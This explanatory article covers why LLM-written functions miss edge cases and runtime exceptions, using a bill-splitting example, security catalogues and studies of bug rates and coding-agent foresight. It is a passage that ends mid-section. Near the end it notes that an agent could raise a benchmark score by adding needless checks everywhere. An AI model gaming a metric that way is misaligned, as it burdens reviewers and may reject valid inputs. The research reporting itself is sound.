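# Missing edge cases and runtime exceptions in LLM-generated functions: why they are left out and how to bring them to a reviewer

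## What edge cases and runtime exceptions are

An edge case is an input or situation at or beyond the limits of normal use, such as an empty list, a zero, the largest number a field can hold, or an unreadable file. A runtime exception is an error that a program signals while it runs, and it stops the function where it occurs unless some code catches it. The two often occur together, but many edge cases produce a wrong answer without an exception.

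Programmers dealt with edge cases and runtime exceptions long before AI could write code. The subject has become pressing again because large language models (LLMs), a type of AI system, now write a good deal of the world's software. People usually ask an LLM for a function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result, by describing the ordinary case, and the code it writes often lacks checks for other cases.

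The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* distinguishes exceptions from syntax errors. The line `while True print('Hello world')` has invalid syntax, so Python rejects it before running it. The line `10 * (1/0)` has valid syntax, but Python raises a `ZeroDivisionError` exception when it tries to do the division. A function can therefore look right, load without errors and work for months before someone passes it an input that raises an exception.

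### Splitting a bill

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that splits a restaurant bill. It should take the total in cents and the number of people, and return a list of shares. The model writes a body of one line:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, n):
    return [total_cents // n] * n
```

The `//` sign divides and rounds down to a whole number. The square brackets put that number in a one-entry list, and `* n` repeats the entry n times. For 100 cents and two people, `100 // 2` is 50, so the result is `[50, 50]`. Four other calls cause problems.

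| Call | One share | Result | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| `split_bill(100, 2)` | 50 | [50, 50] | 100 |
| `split_bill(100, 3)` | 33 | [33, 33, 33] | 99 |
| `split_bill(100, 0)` | none | ZeroDivisionError | none |
| `split_bill(100, -2)` | -50 | [] (an empty list) | 0 |
| `split_bill(-100, 3)` | -34 | [-34, -34, -34] | -102 |

Two rules from the Python documentation's *Built-in Types* explain the odder rows. Whole-number division rounds towards minus infinity, so -33.33 becomes -34, where many people would expect -33. Python treats a negative repeat count as zero, so `[-50] * -2` gives an empty list.

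For any positive n, the shares add up to the total minus the remainder of the division, which lies between 0 and n - 1. Dividing 100 by 3 leaves 1, so the restaurant collects one cent too little. Dividing -100 by 3 leaves 2, because -100 = 3 × (-34) + 2, so the restaurant pays out 102 cents for a 100-cent refund. For a table of thirty, it can lose up to 29 cents on a bill or a refund.

The call with zero people is a loud failure, meaning that it raises an exception or crashes. The calls with three people and with minus two people are silent failures, meaning that they return a wrong result with no sign of a problem. The mistake in [33, 33, 33] becomes apparent only when somebody adds up the shares. The empty list returned for minus two people is arguably worse, because a loop that charges every share in the list will charge nobody and finish normally.

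For (100, 2), the function returns the only right answer. For (100, 3), almost everyone would agree that the shares should add up to 100, but arithmetic doesn't determine who pays the odd cent. A total of -100 might be a refund or a typing mistake. The function's owner, meaning the person or team answerable for what it does, has to decide questions like these. With minus two people, no list can have the right number of entries, so the owner can only choose how the function should refuse.

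Python's choice to return an empty list for a negative count was itself a decision of this sort, and experienced Python programmers have disagreed about it. In *A Horrible Inconsistency*, a message to Python's developers, Brandl (2006) quotes Raymond Hettinger asking why Python does not raise an exception there, and Tim Peters answering with a use case. To right-align text on an 80-column line, a programmer subtracts the text's length from 80 and puts that many blanks in front of it. If the text is longer than 80 characters, the count is negative and the programmer wants no blanks. Four years later, Terry Reedy wrote that he would have made the same operation raise an error (quoted in van Sebille, 2010, *sequence multiplied by -1*). Both positions are reasonable, but the rule that helps align text also lets a function charge a party of minus two nothing for a meal instead of raising an error.

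### How an exception reaches the calling code

Suppose `close_evening` calls `charge_table` for each table in the restaurant, `charge_table` calls `split_bill`, and one table has a headcount of zero.

When `split_bill` reaches `100 // 0`, Python stops running the function, so it returns no list. Python then looks for a handler, which is an `except` clause attached to a `try` statement. The `try` part holds the code that might fail, and the `except` part names a type of exception and holds the code to run if that type occurs. `split_bill` has no `try` statement, so Python looks next in `charge_table`, at the line that called it, and then in `close_evening`. Python runs the first handler that matches and continues after that `try` statement. If no handler matches, the program stops and prints a traceback, which lists the chain of calls and gives the type of the exception on its last line.

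A handler can also respond to an exception, for example by logging it, and then raise it again so that a caller can handle it too. The Python documentation calls this the most common pattern for handlers that catch nearly every type of exception.

The function where an error arises therefore need not be the one that handles it. `split_bill` has only two numbers and cannot find a better headcount, but `charge_table` has the table number and could have a waiter count the guests. However, Python skips the remaining lines of every function between the error and the handler. If `charge_table` recorded the table as paid before making the call, that record is now false.

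### Four kinds of case

Edge cases differ in where the trouble comes from, and the difference matters for what code can sensibly do about them.

Some edge cases are valid inputs at a boundary, such as a single diner, or a bill of 0 cents when everyone had vouchers. The function should return a correct result for these inputs, not raise an exception. The 100-cent bill for three diners also belongs in this group, because the input is valid even though 100 does not divide evenly by three.

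An invalid input breaks a condition the function depends on. Zero diners and minus two diners are invalid. So is the text "100" in place of the number 100, which makes Python raise a TypeError at the division. Such inputs have no correct result, or none that the function was meant to produce, so the code has to respond in some other way.

A function can also fail because of its environment, such as when a file is missing, a network connection drops or the machine runs out of memory. `split_bill` depends only on memory, but a version that read the total from a file would depend on the disk too. The Python documentation has an example that opens a file, reads its first line and converts the line to a whole number. If the file cannot be opened, Python raises an OSError. If the file opens but the line contains words, Python raises a ValueError, which is a case of invalid input even though the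 input came from a file. Environment failures are awkward to test for because the same call can succeed at one time and fail at another.

Unexpected program state is the hardest to picture. The inputs are fine and the disk works, but the program's own records contradict one another, like the table above that counts as paid although nobody has paid. This usually points to a bug elsewhere. Teaching slides from James Madison University recommend assertions for situations that should never occur, and ordinary error handling for conditions the programmer expects. An assertion is a line that checks something the programmer believes is always true, and raises an exception if it is false.

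### Contracts and handling

Whether an input is valid depends on what the function guarantees. A contract records that guarantee in writing by specifying preconditions, which the inputs must meet for the guarantee to apply; postconditions, which the result must meet whenever the preconditions held; and what the function does when a precondition is broken.

A first contract for `split_bill` might have the precondition that n is a whole number of at least 1, and the postconditions that the list has n entries and that they add up to `total_cents`. Under that contract, the result for (100, 3) is a bug, because the input is valid but the shares add up to 99. The calls with 0 and -2 are the caller's mistake, but the contract still has to specify what happens next. The refund is also a bug, because the precondition doesn't limit the total. Adding the condition that `total_cents` must not be negative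 would make the same call an invalid input, without any change to the code.

The request in the example included none of this. This is underspecification, where a request leaves out behaviour that the code must still determine. The one-line body settled every case through Python's general rules for division and repetition, which were not designed specifically for restaurant bills.

On a strict reading of a contract, a caller who breaks a precondition has no claim to anything. Defensive programming takes a more cautious line. The idea, as lecture notes from the University of Belgrade put it, is that bad data should do a routine no harm even when another routine is to blame for it. A common way to get there is a guard clause, a check at the start of a function that rejects or diverts an unsuitable input:

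```python
if n < 1:
    raise ValueError("n must be at least 1")
```

Handling is the general word for what code does in an edge case. The code can raise an exception, compute a proper result, return a default, retry, or pass the error on to its caller. Retrying makes sense for a dropped connection but not for a headcount of zero, which will still be zero the second time. The James Madison University slides list error codes, neutral values and the closest valid value among the possible defaults. For zero diners, a neutral value might be the empty list. The closest valid headcount is 1, but substituting it would assign the entire bill to one person.

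According to the slides, there may also be a trade-off between correctness and robustness. Correctness here means never returning a wrong result, even if the program has to stop, while robustness means keeping the program running, even if some results are inaccurate. For a video player, it is sensible to drop a damaged frame and keep playing. For code that moves money, stopping is usually better, though a restaurant that can't print any bills on a busy night might prefer that the program keep running.

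### Tests, oracles and pass@1

A test runs a function on a chosen input and checks the output. The oracle is whatever determines whether the output is right, such as a person, a contract, or a reference program that already gives correct answers. A simple partial oracle for `split_bill` is to check that the shares add up to the total. This catches the missing cent and the 102-cent refund, even if no one has decided who pays the odd cent. But it would also accept [100, 0, 0] for three people, so the contract sketched above needs another postcondition, perhaps that no two shares differ by more than one cent.

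A hidden test is a scoring test that the person or model writing the code has not seen. Benchmarks for code-writing models rely on hidden tests, and a common score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all the tests. If a model writes one program for each of 200 tasks and 150 of the programs pass all their tests, its pass@1 is 75 percent. This score depends heavily on which inputs the tests include. The one-line `split_bill` counts as a success if (100, 2) is the only test, but as a failure if (100, 3) is added with any oracle that checks the sum.

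### The stake for security

Attackers have good reason to look for inputs that ordinary users never send. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses hosted by the American nonprofit MITRE, has entries for the problems these inputs can cause.

MITRE's *CWE-20*, "Improper Input Validation", covers products that accept data without properly checking that it has the properties needed to process it safely and correctly. Those properties include type, size, range, consistency with other data, and conformity to business rules. MITRE's example of breaking a business rule is entering "boat" where the program expects a colour, which would pass a check for letters. MITRE lists crashes and memory exhaustion among the consequences, and `split_bill` is open to both. Someone who controls n can crash it by sending 0, or can send a billion, which makes the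 list alone take up about eight gigabytes on an ordinary 64-bit machine.

MITRE's *CWE-703*, "Improper Check or Handling of Exceptional Conditions", is much broader and covers any failure to anticipate or handle conditions that rarely occur in normal operation. One of its real-world examples is a cryptocurrency library that could silently default to an insecure source of random numbers instead of reporting a failure, which led to Bitcoin wallets with keys that were not unique. The rarity of such conditions offers little protection. According to CWE-754, a narrower entry reproduced in the University of Bamberg's *Improper Check for Unusual or Exceptional Conditions*, attackers may cause the unusual conditions on purpose.

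The same concern appears in the Top 10, a list of the most critical security risks to web applications from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. The current edition ranks "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" (A10:2025) tenth (OWASP, 2025). MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* maps 24 weaknesses to this category, including CWE-703 but not CWE-20. They include division by zero, uncaught exceptions, and less obvious faults such as detecting an error and taking no action.

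Runtime exceptions that crash a program can also be security weaknesses. O'Reilly's *Failure to Handle Errors Correctly* explains that any fault that makes a program crash or restart is a denial-of-service problem, especially on a server, where one person's bad input can cut off everyone else. In *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, Basic and Giaretta (2026) list CWE-20 (improper input validation) for six of the 21 studies they reviewed on weaknesses in LLM-generated code.

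## Which cases models leave out, and how often

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2024) is one of the first detailed counts of bugs in LLM-written functions. It covers 333 faulty Python functions written by three models of the time: CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and OpenAI's Codex, the model behind GitHub Copilot. Each model was given a function's opening line and a short description, both from a real open-source project. Two reviewers read every function and sorted the bugs into ten patterns. The "missing corner case", where the code works except for some overlooked edge cases, was the second most common at 15.27 percent. The most common, at 20.77 percent, was "misinterpretation", where the code does something other than the task described.

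These are percentages of labels, because 38 percent of the functions had more than one label. Roughly 75 of the 333 functions, or more than a fifth, had a missing corner case.

One task was to check whether a computer's name or address refers to the machine running the code. Codex wrote a function that accepts `localhost` and two standard numeric addresses. The project's own function also accepts the machine's name on its network. The reviewers judged Codex's version against the project's function, so they labelled it as missing a case. But the description didn't mention network names, and a human developer who had read only the description might well have accepted only the same three values.

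The pattern was more common in functions that use libraries. It made up 10.41 percent of the labels for self-contained functions, 17.84 percent for functions that use Python's standard library, and 22.35 percent for functions that also use public libraries. This is probably because a short description rarely covers how a library handles edge cases.

Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers who use LLMs. Of the ten patterns, respondents rated only the missing corner case above 3 on a five-point scale of how hard it is to diagnose. One respondent warned that such code looks reasonable, yet "you might be unaware of all the ways it could fail".

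### Why rates from different studies cannot be compared

Missing corner cases made up 5.58 percent of the labels for CodeGen, 19.86 percent for PanGu-Coder and 23.53 percent for Codex. Codex was the strongest of the three models, and its high share does not mean it was the worst at edge cases. Code has to work fairly well before a missing corner case can be identified as the problem, and CodeGen's functions often had syntax errors or broke off halfway.

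Suppose an old model gets 60 out of 100 tasks wrong, 9 of them because of a missing case, and its successor gets 20 wrong, 5 of them for that reason. The share of faulty functions that fail because of a missing case has risen from 15 to 25 percent, although their number has fallen from 9 to 5.

Someone who has just generated a function wants to know how often such functions lack a check they need. Readers cannot work this out from a study that starts with faulty functions, because it has no count of the correct ones. Its percentages show only how common each kind of fault is among faulty functions.

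Studies also differ in their tasks and in how they look for bugs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 126 studies and now covers work up to June 2026. Of the studies that name a programming language, 48 percent used Python and 27 percent Java. Half relied on well-known public problem sets, while others used coursework, contest problems or tasks the researchers wrote. To find bugs, 39 percent ran the code, 35 percent used tools that analyse code without running it, and 28 percent had people read it.

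Each of these methods finds different omissions. Running `split_bill` on (100, 2) reveals nothing wrong, but a person reading the code may notice that it doesn't handle zero diners. A reader could likewise spot the omission in an example that Gao and colleagues reproduce, where a ChatGPT function for swapping two list entries doesn't handle a position outside the list. An analysis tool might miss both omissions and report an unused variable instead. Averaging such results would give a number with no clear meaning.

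### What makes generated programs crash

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) gives a better idea of the kinds of runtime exception to expect because it covers a much larger collection of programs. It analyses 86,726 LLM-written programs that failed, 52,669 with compile errors and 34,057 with runtime errors.

Most of the programs come from the benchmark in *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), which has 1,651 contest-style programming problems. In each, a program reads input in a fixed format and prints an answer. Four small open models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash each wrote five solutions per problem in each language. For the error study, the researchers added a larger open model, GPT-oss:120b, and a second prompt style that asks for step-by-step reasoning. They left out Python because many mistakes that other languages catch during compilation appear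 only at runtime in Python.

GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the errors by cause. On 300 runtime errors that two experts had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs in 81 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the language. The table gives the main causes of runtime errors under the plain prompt, as shares of all runtime errors in each language.

| Cause of the runtime error | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
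| Position outside a list or memory block | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Number too large for its type (overflow) | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |
| Wrong assumption about the input's format | 4.3% | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| Out of memory | 10.7% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| Function calls itself too many times | 8.0% | 14.3% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Division by zero | 4.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Out-of-bounds errors, in the top row, are the most common kind in every language except Rust. In one Java program, a loop computes each entry of a list from the entry two places earlier. At position 1, it looks up position -1, which doesn't exist. The code is right for every later position, so a reader can easily miss the mistake. A caller of `split_bill` can run into the same kind of error. The function returns an empty list for minus two people, and if `charge_table` then reads the first share from that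 list, Python raises an exception in `charge_table` rather than where the mistake is.

Division by zero, the error that `split_bill` raises, is rare by comparison. A reviewer with little time should look first at the start and end of each loop and at every place where the code picks an item from a list.

The overflow row reflects the languages more than the models. A common type of whole number holds values up to 2,147,483,647. In debug mode, which programmers use during development, Rust stops the program if a calculation goes beyond the limit. One of the Rust programs in the collection raised a number to a power without checking the size of the result, and crashed. In Java, the same calculation wraps round to another value, often a negative one, and the program carries on. C and C++ generally give no warning either. Python's whole numbers grow as needed, so `split_bill` is safe from overflow,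 but a Java version that added up a restaurant chain's takings in cents could report a large negative total at a little over 21 million dollars.

Nogueira and colleagues counted 2,508 overflow errors in Rust and 220 in Java for the same set of problems. They infer that generated code in the other languages may often contain unnoticed arithmetic faults. That seems right, though the two counts don't measure exactly the same thing, because positions in a Rust list cannot be negative. Subtracting 1 from position 0 is therefore an overflow in Rust, whereas in Java it gives -1 and then an out-of-bounds error.

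Input errors follow a similar pattern. The usual Java and Rust functions for reading input keep lines intact and reject text they cannot interpret, so an unexpected blank line raises an exception. The usual C and C++ functions skip whitespace, so the program may compute a wrong answer from the wrong values. The low figures for C and C++ therefore don't show that generated code in those languages reads its input correctly.

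Stronger models had fewer runtime errors, but the kinds of errors were similar. In Java, GPT-oss:120b had 132 runtime errors, of which 41.7 percent were out-of-bounds errors, compared with 49.8 percent of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model's 924. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed each category's share of the Java errors by at most 3.5 percentage points.

The researchers also gave the models the error report and let them try again up to twice. Depending on the type of runtime error, between 62.5 and 75.3 percent of the programs still failed to compile or crashed. Only 3.6 to 9.9 percent passed all their tests. The rest, between 20.1 and 33.9 percent, ran to the end but printed a wrong answer. For every type of error, wrong answers were more than twice as common as full repairs, so when feedback stopped these models' programs from crashing, it usually left a bug that no longer raised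 an error.

These results are a limited guide to current models. Most of the seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Contest problems have strict input formats, which probably inflates the number of input errors, and they involve no other files, users or network. The collection also excludes every program that ran to the end and gave a wrong answer, so it would have missed the bug in `split_bill`, which collects 99 cents on a 100-cent bill.

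### Inputs that newer models still miss

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) gave newer models short requests like those a colleague might write, for tasks such as splitting a sum of money or finding a median. One task was to turn text like "2-5" into the list of whole numbers from 2 to 5, and text like "7" into a list with one entry. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote careful code that removed stray blanks, handled single numbers and raised a clear error for a reversed range such as "5-1".

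The code didn't check for an empty text, for "1-2-3" or for a range that starts with a negative number, such as "-3-5". In all three cases, it passes a fragment that isn't a number to Python's conversion function, which raises an exception whose message doesn't indicate that the range is malformed. Opus had mentioned the negative case as an assumption but didn't change the code. Every model Haeri and Ghelichi tried, including the strongest, left out checks like these.

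These omissions are milder than those in `split_bill`. The code still raises an exception, of the same type that Opus chose for the reversed range, so the main effect is that someone spends longer working out what went wrong. The lack of an upper limit is more serious, and the example's commentary leaves it out. The input "1-1000000000" makes Python build a list of a billion numbers, just as a huge headcount does in `split_bill`.

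The researchers chose most of these tasks because their requests have hidden edge cases, so the results cannot show how often models miss edge cases in everyday requests. They do suggest that code by a recent model will already have some guard clauses, probably for the most obvious mistakes. A reviewer can infer little from these clauses about how the code handles less obvious inputs.

The tests that models write have similar gaps. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.6-flash, write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. The researchers listed the boundary values that a tester should try for each input of each function, then checked whether the tests included them. They scored only tests that ran successfully.

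| Kind of input | Share of applicable cases covered |
|---|---|
| True and false | above 93% |
| Empty (such as a text with no characters) | 38.8% |
| Null (no value at all) | 34.8% |
| Negative number | 23.8% |

If an input can only be true or false, its type practically determines the test cases. To include a negative number, the model has to account for what the number represents and whether a caller might pass a value that makes no sense. The call `split_bill(100, -2)` belongs to the group that these tests covered least.

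The tests were also poor at checking code for failures, scoring 0.100 for exception handlers on a scale from 0 to 1. The same gaps appeared in a comparison set of 700 simpler functions, though they were smaller. So when a model writes both a function and its tests, passing every test is weak evidence that the function handles null, empty and negative inputs correctly.

### Defects that surface later

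In a real project, code can also go wrong because of how other people use it, and no list of boundary values will reveal these problems. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies whether coding agents, which are LLMs that can read and edit a project's files and run commands, anticipate them. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, has 212 pairs of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). In each pair, the first change did its job but introduced a defect, which the second repaired. The median gap was 88 days.

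One case comes from Pytest, a widely used testing tool for Python. A contributor changed how Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds the outside packages a project uses. The new code looked for Python's standard marker file and passed review. But conda, a popular package manager, doesn't create that file. Twenty-three days later, Pytest was found to be collecting test files from inside installed packages.

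Patel and colleagues started with 11,609 candidate pairs from 35 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Each pair matched a repair with the earlier change suspected of causing the defect. For some pairs, the maintainers had said which change caused the defect. For most, the researchers used SZZ, an algorithm that takes the lines a repair deletes or rewrites and finds the earlier change they came from. SZZ can pick the wrong change, such as one that only reformatted the line, so two LLM judges assessed the candidates and removed those where the repair was a new feature or the earlier change hadn't caused the defect.

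The researchers rebuilt each project as it stood before and after both changes, and ran the tests. The tests for each change had to fail before it and pass after it. The tests for the repair also had to fail right after the original change, which confirms that the defect was already there. Next, an LLM wrote a new description of each original task, and the researchers discarded any description that was unclear, revealed the defect or required the faulty approach. That left 492 pairs, from which they drew the 212.

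The judges were tested on 376 repairs whose true cause the maintainers had stated. SZZ named a change as the cause for 262 of them and was wrong for 90. The judges rejected 77 of the 90 wrong answers and 18 of the 172 right ones, so the error rate fell from 34.4 percent to 7.8 percent among the answers they kept. A co-author who had not helped build the benchmark checked a tenth of its pairs of repair and cause, and agreed with 90.9 percent of them.

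Each agent received the project as it stood before the original change, along with the task description, and had no information about the later defect. The main score is the foresight resolve rate (FRR):

FRR = (tasks in which the agent passes all tests for the original change and all tests for the later repair) ÷ (all tasks)

An agent gets no credit for avoiding the defect if it fails the task itself, or if it breaks something that used to work.

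Across eleven models, agents resolved 60.7 percent of the original tasks on average, but their average FRR was 14.8 percent. About three in four of the solutions that passed every test for the task still had the defect that the project later had to repair. Claude Opus 5 had the highest FRR, at 24.5 percent. Qwen3.8 Flash Next resolved the most tasks, 92.0 percent, with an FRR of 20.8 percent. Unfair pairs cannot explain much of the low average FRR. If 8 percent of the pairs were unfair and every agent failed them, the average FRR on the rest would be about 16 percent.

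Agents foresaw silent defects, which don't cause a crash, less often than loud ones. The average FRR was 12.5 percent for the 129 silent defects and 18.5 percent for the 83 loud ones. Ten of the eleven models did better on loud defects, and the exception rarely foresaw either kind. The agents also resolved slightly fewer of the tasks with silent defects, but that explains only about one point of the six-point gap.

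#### A one-line repair that all eleven models missed

In one task, the agent had to modify a Python library that builds classes from lists of fields. The library checked the order of the fields and then called a user-supplied function that could alter the list, and the agent had to move the check after the call.

Many users' functions returned a generator. This is a Python object that produces its items one at a time, and only once. The bill-splitting example can show the effect:

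```python
shares = (100 // 3 for _ in range(3))
sum(shares)   # 99
sum(shares)   # 0
```

The first `sum` uses up all three shares, so the second has nothing left to add. In the library, the check on the field order also used up the generator, leaving no fields for the next step. The project fixed this with one line that copies the generator's output into a tuple, a fixed list that code can read repeatedly. None of the eleven models handled this problem.

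Each step of the new order is correct on its own, and the code works for any user who returns an ordinary list. An agent could have spotted the defect only by asking what else users return and how many times the new code reads it. A reviewer can ask the same questions about any input that the code reads twice.

#### Finding the defect is harder than repairing it

To test whether the agents failed because they couldn't write the repairs, Patel and colleagues described the defects to five of the models and asked for repairs. The models succeeded in 91.2 percent of cases on average, compared with an average FRR of 19.9 percent when they weren't told about the defect.

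The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the FRR also requires the agent to complete the original task. These five models did so 74.5 percent of the time, so their average FRR could not have been higher than that even if they had foreseen every defect. The gap between 19.9 and 74.5 percent is still very large, and it supports the researchers' conclusion that the difficulty is noticing the defect. This is encouraging for reviewers, because one who can name the missing case will usually get a working repair from the same model that overlooked it.

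### What happens when people ask for foresight

Patel and colleagues tested two ways of asking an agent to think about edge cases, using three models. In the first, they added a proactive prompt to the task description, telling the agent to work out which inputs the description didn't name, look at how other code calls the part it was changing, and leave unrelated code alone. The second was a self-review after the agent had finished, in which the review command built into its software had it inspect its own changes and fix any problems it found. The table gives the results in rounded percentages.

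| Model | Instruction | Tasks resolved | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 84 | 18 |
| | proactive prompt | 83 | 32 |
| | self-review | 70 | 24 |
| | both | 70 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | none | 78 | 25 |
| | proactive prompt | 75 | 33 |
| | self-review | 68 | 36 |
| | both | 65 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | 60 | 17 |
| | proactive prompt | 45 | 14 |
| | self-review | 57 | 18 |
| | both | 42 | 14 |

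These figures show that review tools raised the FRR for all three models, although the paper's introduction states that they did not. The proactive prompt also helped the two stronger models and had very little downside for GPT-5.6 Sol. With Sonnet 5, the prompt led the agent to complete far fewer tasks and avoid fewer defects.

Self-review reduced the number of original tasks completed more for the stronger models. With it, Opus 5 avoided the later defect in 76 tasks instead of 52, but completed only 145 of the original tasks, down from 165. A task from aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, shows how trying to prevent later defects can interfere with the original task. The original change fixed a fault in how the library handled cancelled requests, but did not properly distinguish between closing a connection and releasing it for reuse. Without special instructions, Opus 5 made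 the same mistake as the human contributor. With the proactive prompt, it avoided the mistake but also tidied up some other code, and the tests for the original task failed.

It is therefore worth asking a strong model for edge cases, as long as someone reruns the original task's tests afterwards. But the best FRR in the table is 36 percent, far below what the same model achieves when it is told what the defect is.

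These results don't show that agents are worse at foresight than people. Every defect in Foresight-SWE got into its project because the human contributors and the reviewers who approved their changes missed it, so a developer who repeated the original work would score zero. The benchmark also covers only defects that somebody found and repaired, so an agent gets no credit for avoiding one that nobody has noticed.

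Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the score also doesn't penalise needless defensive code. An agent could raise its FRR by adding checks everywhere, even for situations that cannot arise. The reviewer would then have more code to read, and some of those checks might reject valid inputs that no test covers.

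## Why the cases are left out

Researchers have proposed several explanations for missing edge cases in LLM-written code. The request may not specify what the code should do, or the person who wrote it may not have thought of the case. Examples in the prompt may steer the model towards ordinary inputs. The model may come close to writing a check and then write something else. The tests used to score models may not cover the case. Some of these explanations have much stronger evidence than others, and several can apply to the same function.

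### Requests that leave the behaviour open

A request to translate code from one programming language to another seems to leave nothing open, because the existing code already determines what the program does. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* has an example where this isn't true. An engineer at Trail of Bits, a software security company, asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number. All three gave the same Python code:

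```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

The two versions differ when n is the largest number the C type can hold. Python returns a larger number, but C doesn't define the result, so the program may wrap around, crash or do something else.

The engineer counts this as a change of meaning that all three models missed. That is a little harsh, since the Python function gives the same result for every input that has a defined result in C. The models also couldn't tell from the C code what should happen for the largest number. The C programmer may have known that it would never come up, or may have relied on how one particular compiler wraps numbers around, and the code would look the same either way. Even a more careful model could only have raised the question.

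The engineer also describes a case where missing context led Claude to the wrong fix. Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that finds copied code, crashed on a user's project, and the user asked Claude to fix it. Claude blamed a function that calls itself, because Python programs can crash when a function does this too many times. It rewrote the function, which stopped the crash but also left the tool with no output. The engineer knew that the function never calls itself more than a few times, so the edge case Claude guarded against could not arise. The crash came from an edge case Claude had missed, in which two files had names that differed only in capitalisation. A Mac normally treats such names as the same.

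These anecdotes cannot show how often unclear requests are to blame. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide some numbers in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*. They gave GPT-4 and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder 2,268 short problems in Python and Java, and studied the programs that were valid code but failed a test or crashed. For each mistake, they proposed a reason, changed the problem to remove that reason, and asked the model again. If the new program passed every test, they considered the reason confirmed.

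| Reason for the mistake | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Misleading wording in the problem | 56.19% |
| Poor or too few examples of inputs and outputs | 21.26% |
| Wrong knowledge from training | 5.71% |
| Overlooked edge case | 4.86% |
| Misleading function name | 4.44% |
| Position of an instruction in the prompt | 4.12% |

(The published shares add up to slightly less than 97 percent.)

Misleading wording is by far the largest category, at 56 percent, but much of it has little to do with edge cases. One problem asked whether two words "have the same characters". The model misunderstood the main task and compared how often each letter appeared, when the tests required only the same set of letters. Unclear requests therefore cause many mistakes, but the 56 percent figure doesn't measure how many missing checks they cause.

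### People leave out the same cases

Software teams wrote incomplete requests long before they wrote prompts. They often write requests as use cases, which describe how a user and a system work together to reach a goal. A full use case has a main scenario, in which everything goes well, and alternative scenarios for when something goes wrong.

*Adopting Use Case Descriptions for Requirements Specification* (Frattini and Frattini, 2025) examined 1,188 requirements written between 2020 and 2024 at a large software company with Swedish origins, for a system that handles telecoms customers, orders and billing. The requirements contained 1,192 use cases, of which 839 (70.4 percent) were only a title and 273 followed a full template. Of the use cases that followed the template, 57.1 percent had alternative scenarios, 21.2 percent had preconditions and about 11 percent had postconditions. Even when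 the template had a place for preconditions and postconditions, people usually left them out.

This evidence comes from one company, and two of its managers suspected that many of the bare titles were technical requirements that didn't suit the format. Where a section is missing, the team may still have settled the matter in conversation, but a model that receives only the written requirement won't have that information.

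People also struggle to name exceptional cases when that is their only task. In *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases*, Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues (2015) removed every exceptional event from 33 use cases and gave 18 students and 82 professionals an hour to work out what could go wrong at each step. Typical answers were that data was missing or a credit card had expired.

Half the participants worked however they liked, and the others used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method engineers developed for chemical plants. In a plant, reviewers combine an attribute such as pressure or temperature with a keyword such as "more" or "no", and ask what the combination would mean. The software version replaces these attributes with input and output data, stored data, and time. For `split_bill`, combining "input data" with "no" would suggest a missing headcount.

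Each participant's score was the number of events they found, divided by the number all participants together found for the same steps. The averages in the table exclude 18 professionals whose work was incomplete.

| Participants | Without a method | With HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 17% | 26% |
| Professionals | 15% | 19% |

The method helped, but students who used it got through only 0.64 steps a minute, compared with 2.23 for the others. The scores look worse than they are, because they compare each person with the pooled ideas of dozens of people, and some of those ideas may not matter much in practice. On the other hand, the researchers had already removed most technical failures, such as a lost connection to the server, so the participants' task was narrower than a programmer's. One person's list of exceptional cases is evidently far from complete, even when that person is a professional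 whose only task is to write it.

According to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, many developers first write the code that interests them or that they are under pressure to deliver, which is rarely the error handling. Shah, Görg and Harrold (2010) studied developers in industry and found that novices tend to ignore exceptions because handling them is complex. Experts considered exception handling crucial and confirmed that novices neglect it. *An Exploratory Study on Exception Handling Bugs in Java Programs* combines a survey of 154 developers with an analysis of 220 bugs. It reports that exception handling has a reputation as the least understood, documented and tested part of a system, but also that very little research had looked at the actual bugs, so some of this reputation rests on opinion.

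Models learn to program largely from code that people wrote, so they may have picked up the habit of leaving error handling until later. None of these studies tests that idea. Chen and colleagues traced 5.71 percent of cases to wrong knowledge from training, but their example is a different kind of mistake, in which a model used Python's function for splitting text as if it worked like Java's.

### Examples that cover only ordinary inputs

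A prompt often includes an example or two. Someone asking for `split_bill` might write that splitting 100 cents between two people should give [50, 50]. The one-line function returns that result, and nothing in the example suggests that the division might leave a remainder.

Chen and colleagues think examples like this can lead a model to overlook edge cases. In one of their problems, GPT-4 wrote a function that failed when the input was null instead of a list. When they added the sentence "You must consider all possible cases" to the prompt, the new function handled both null and empty inputs.

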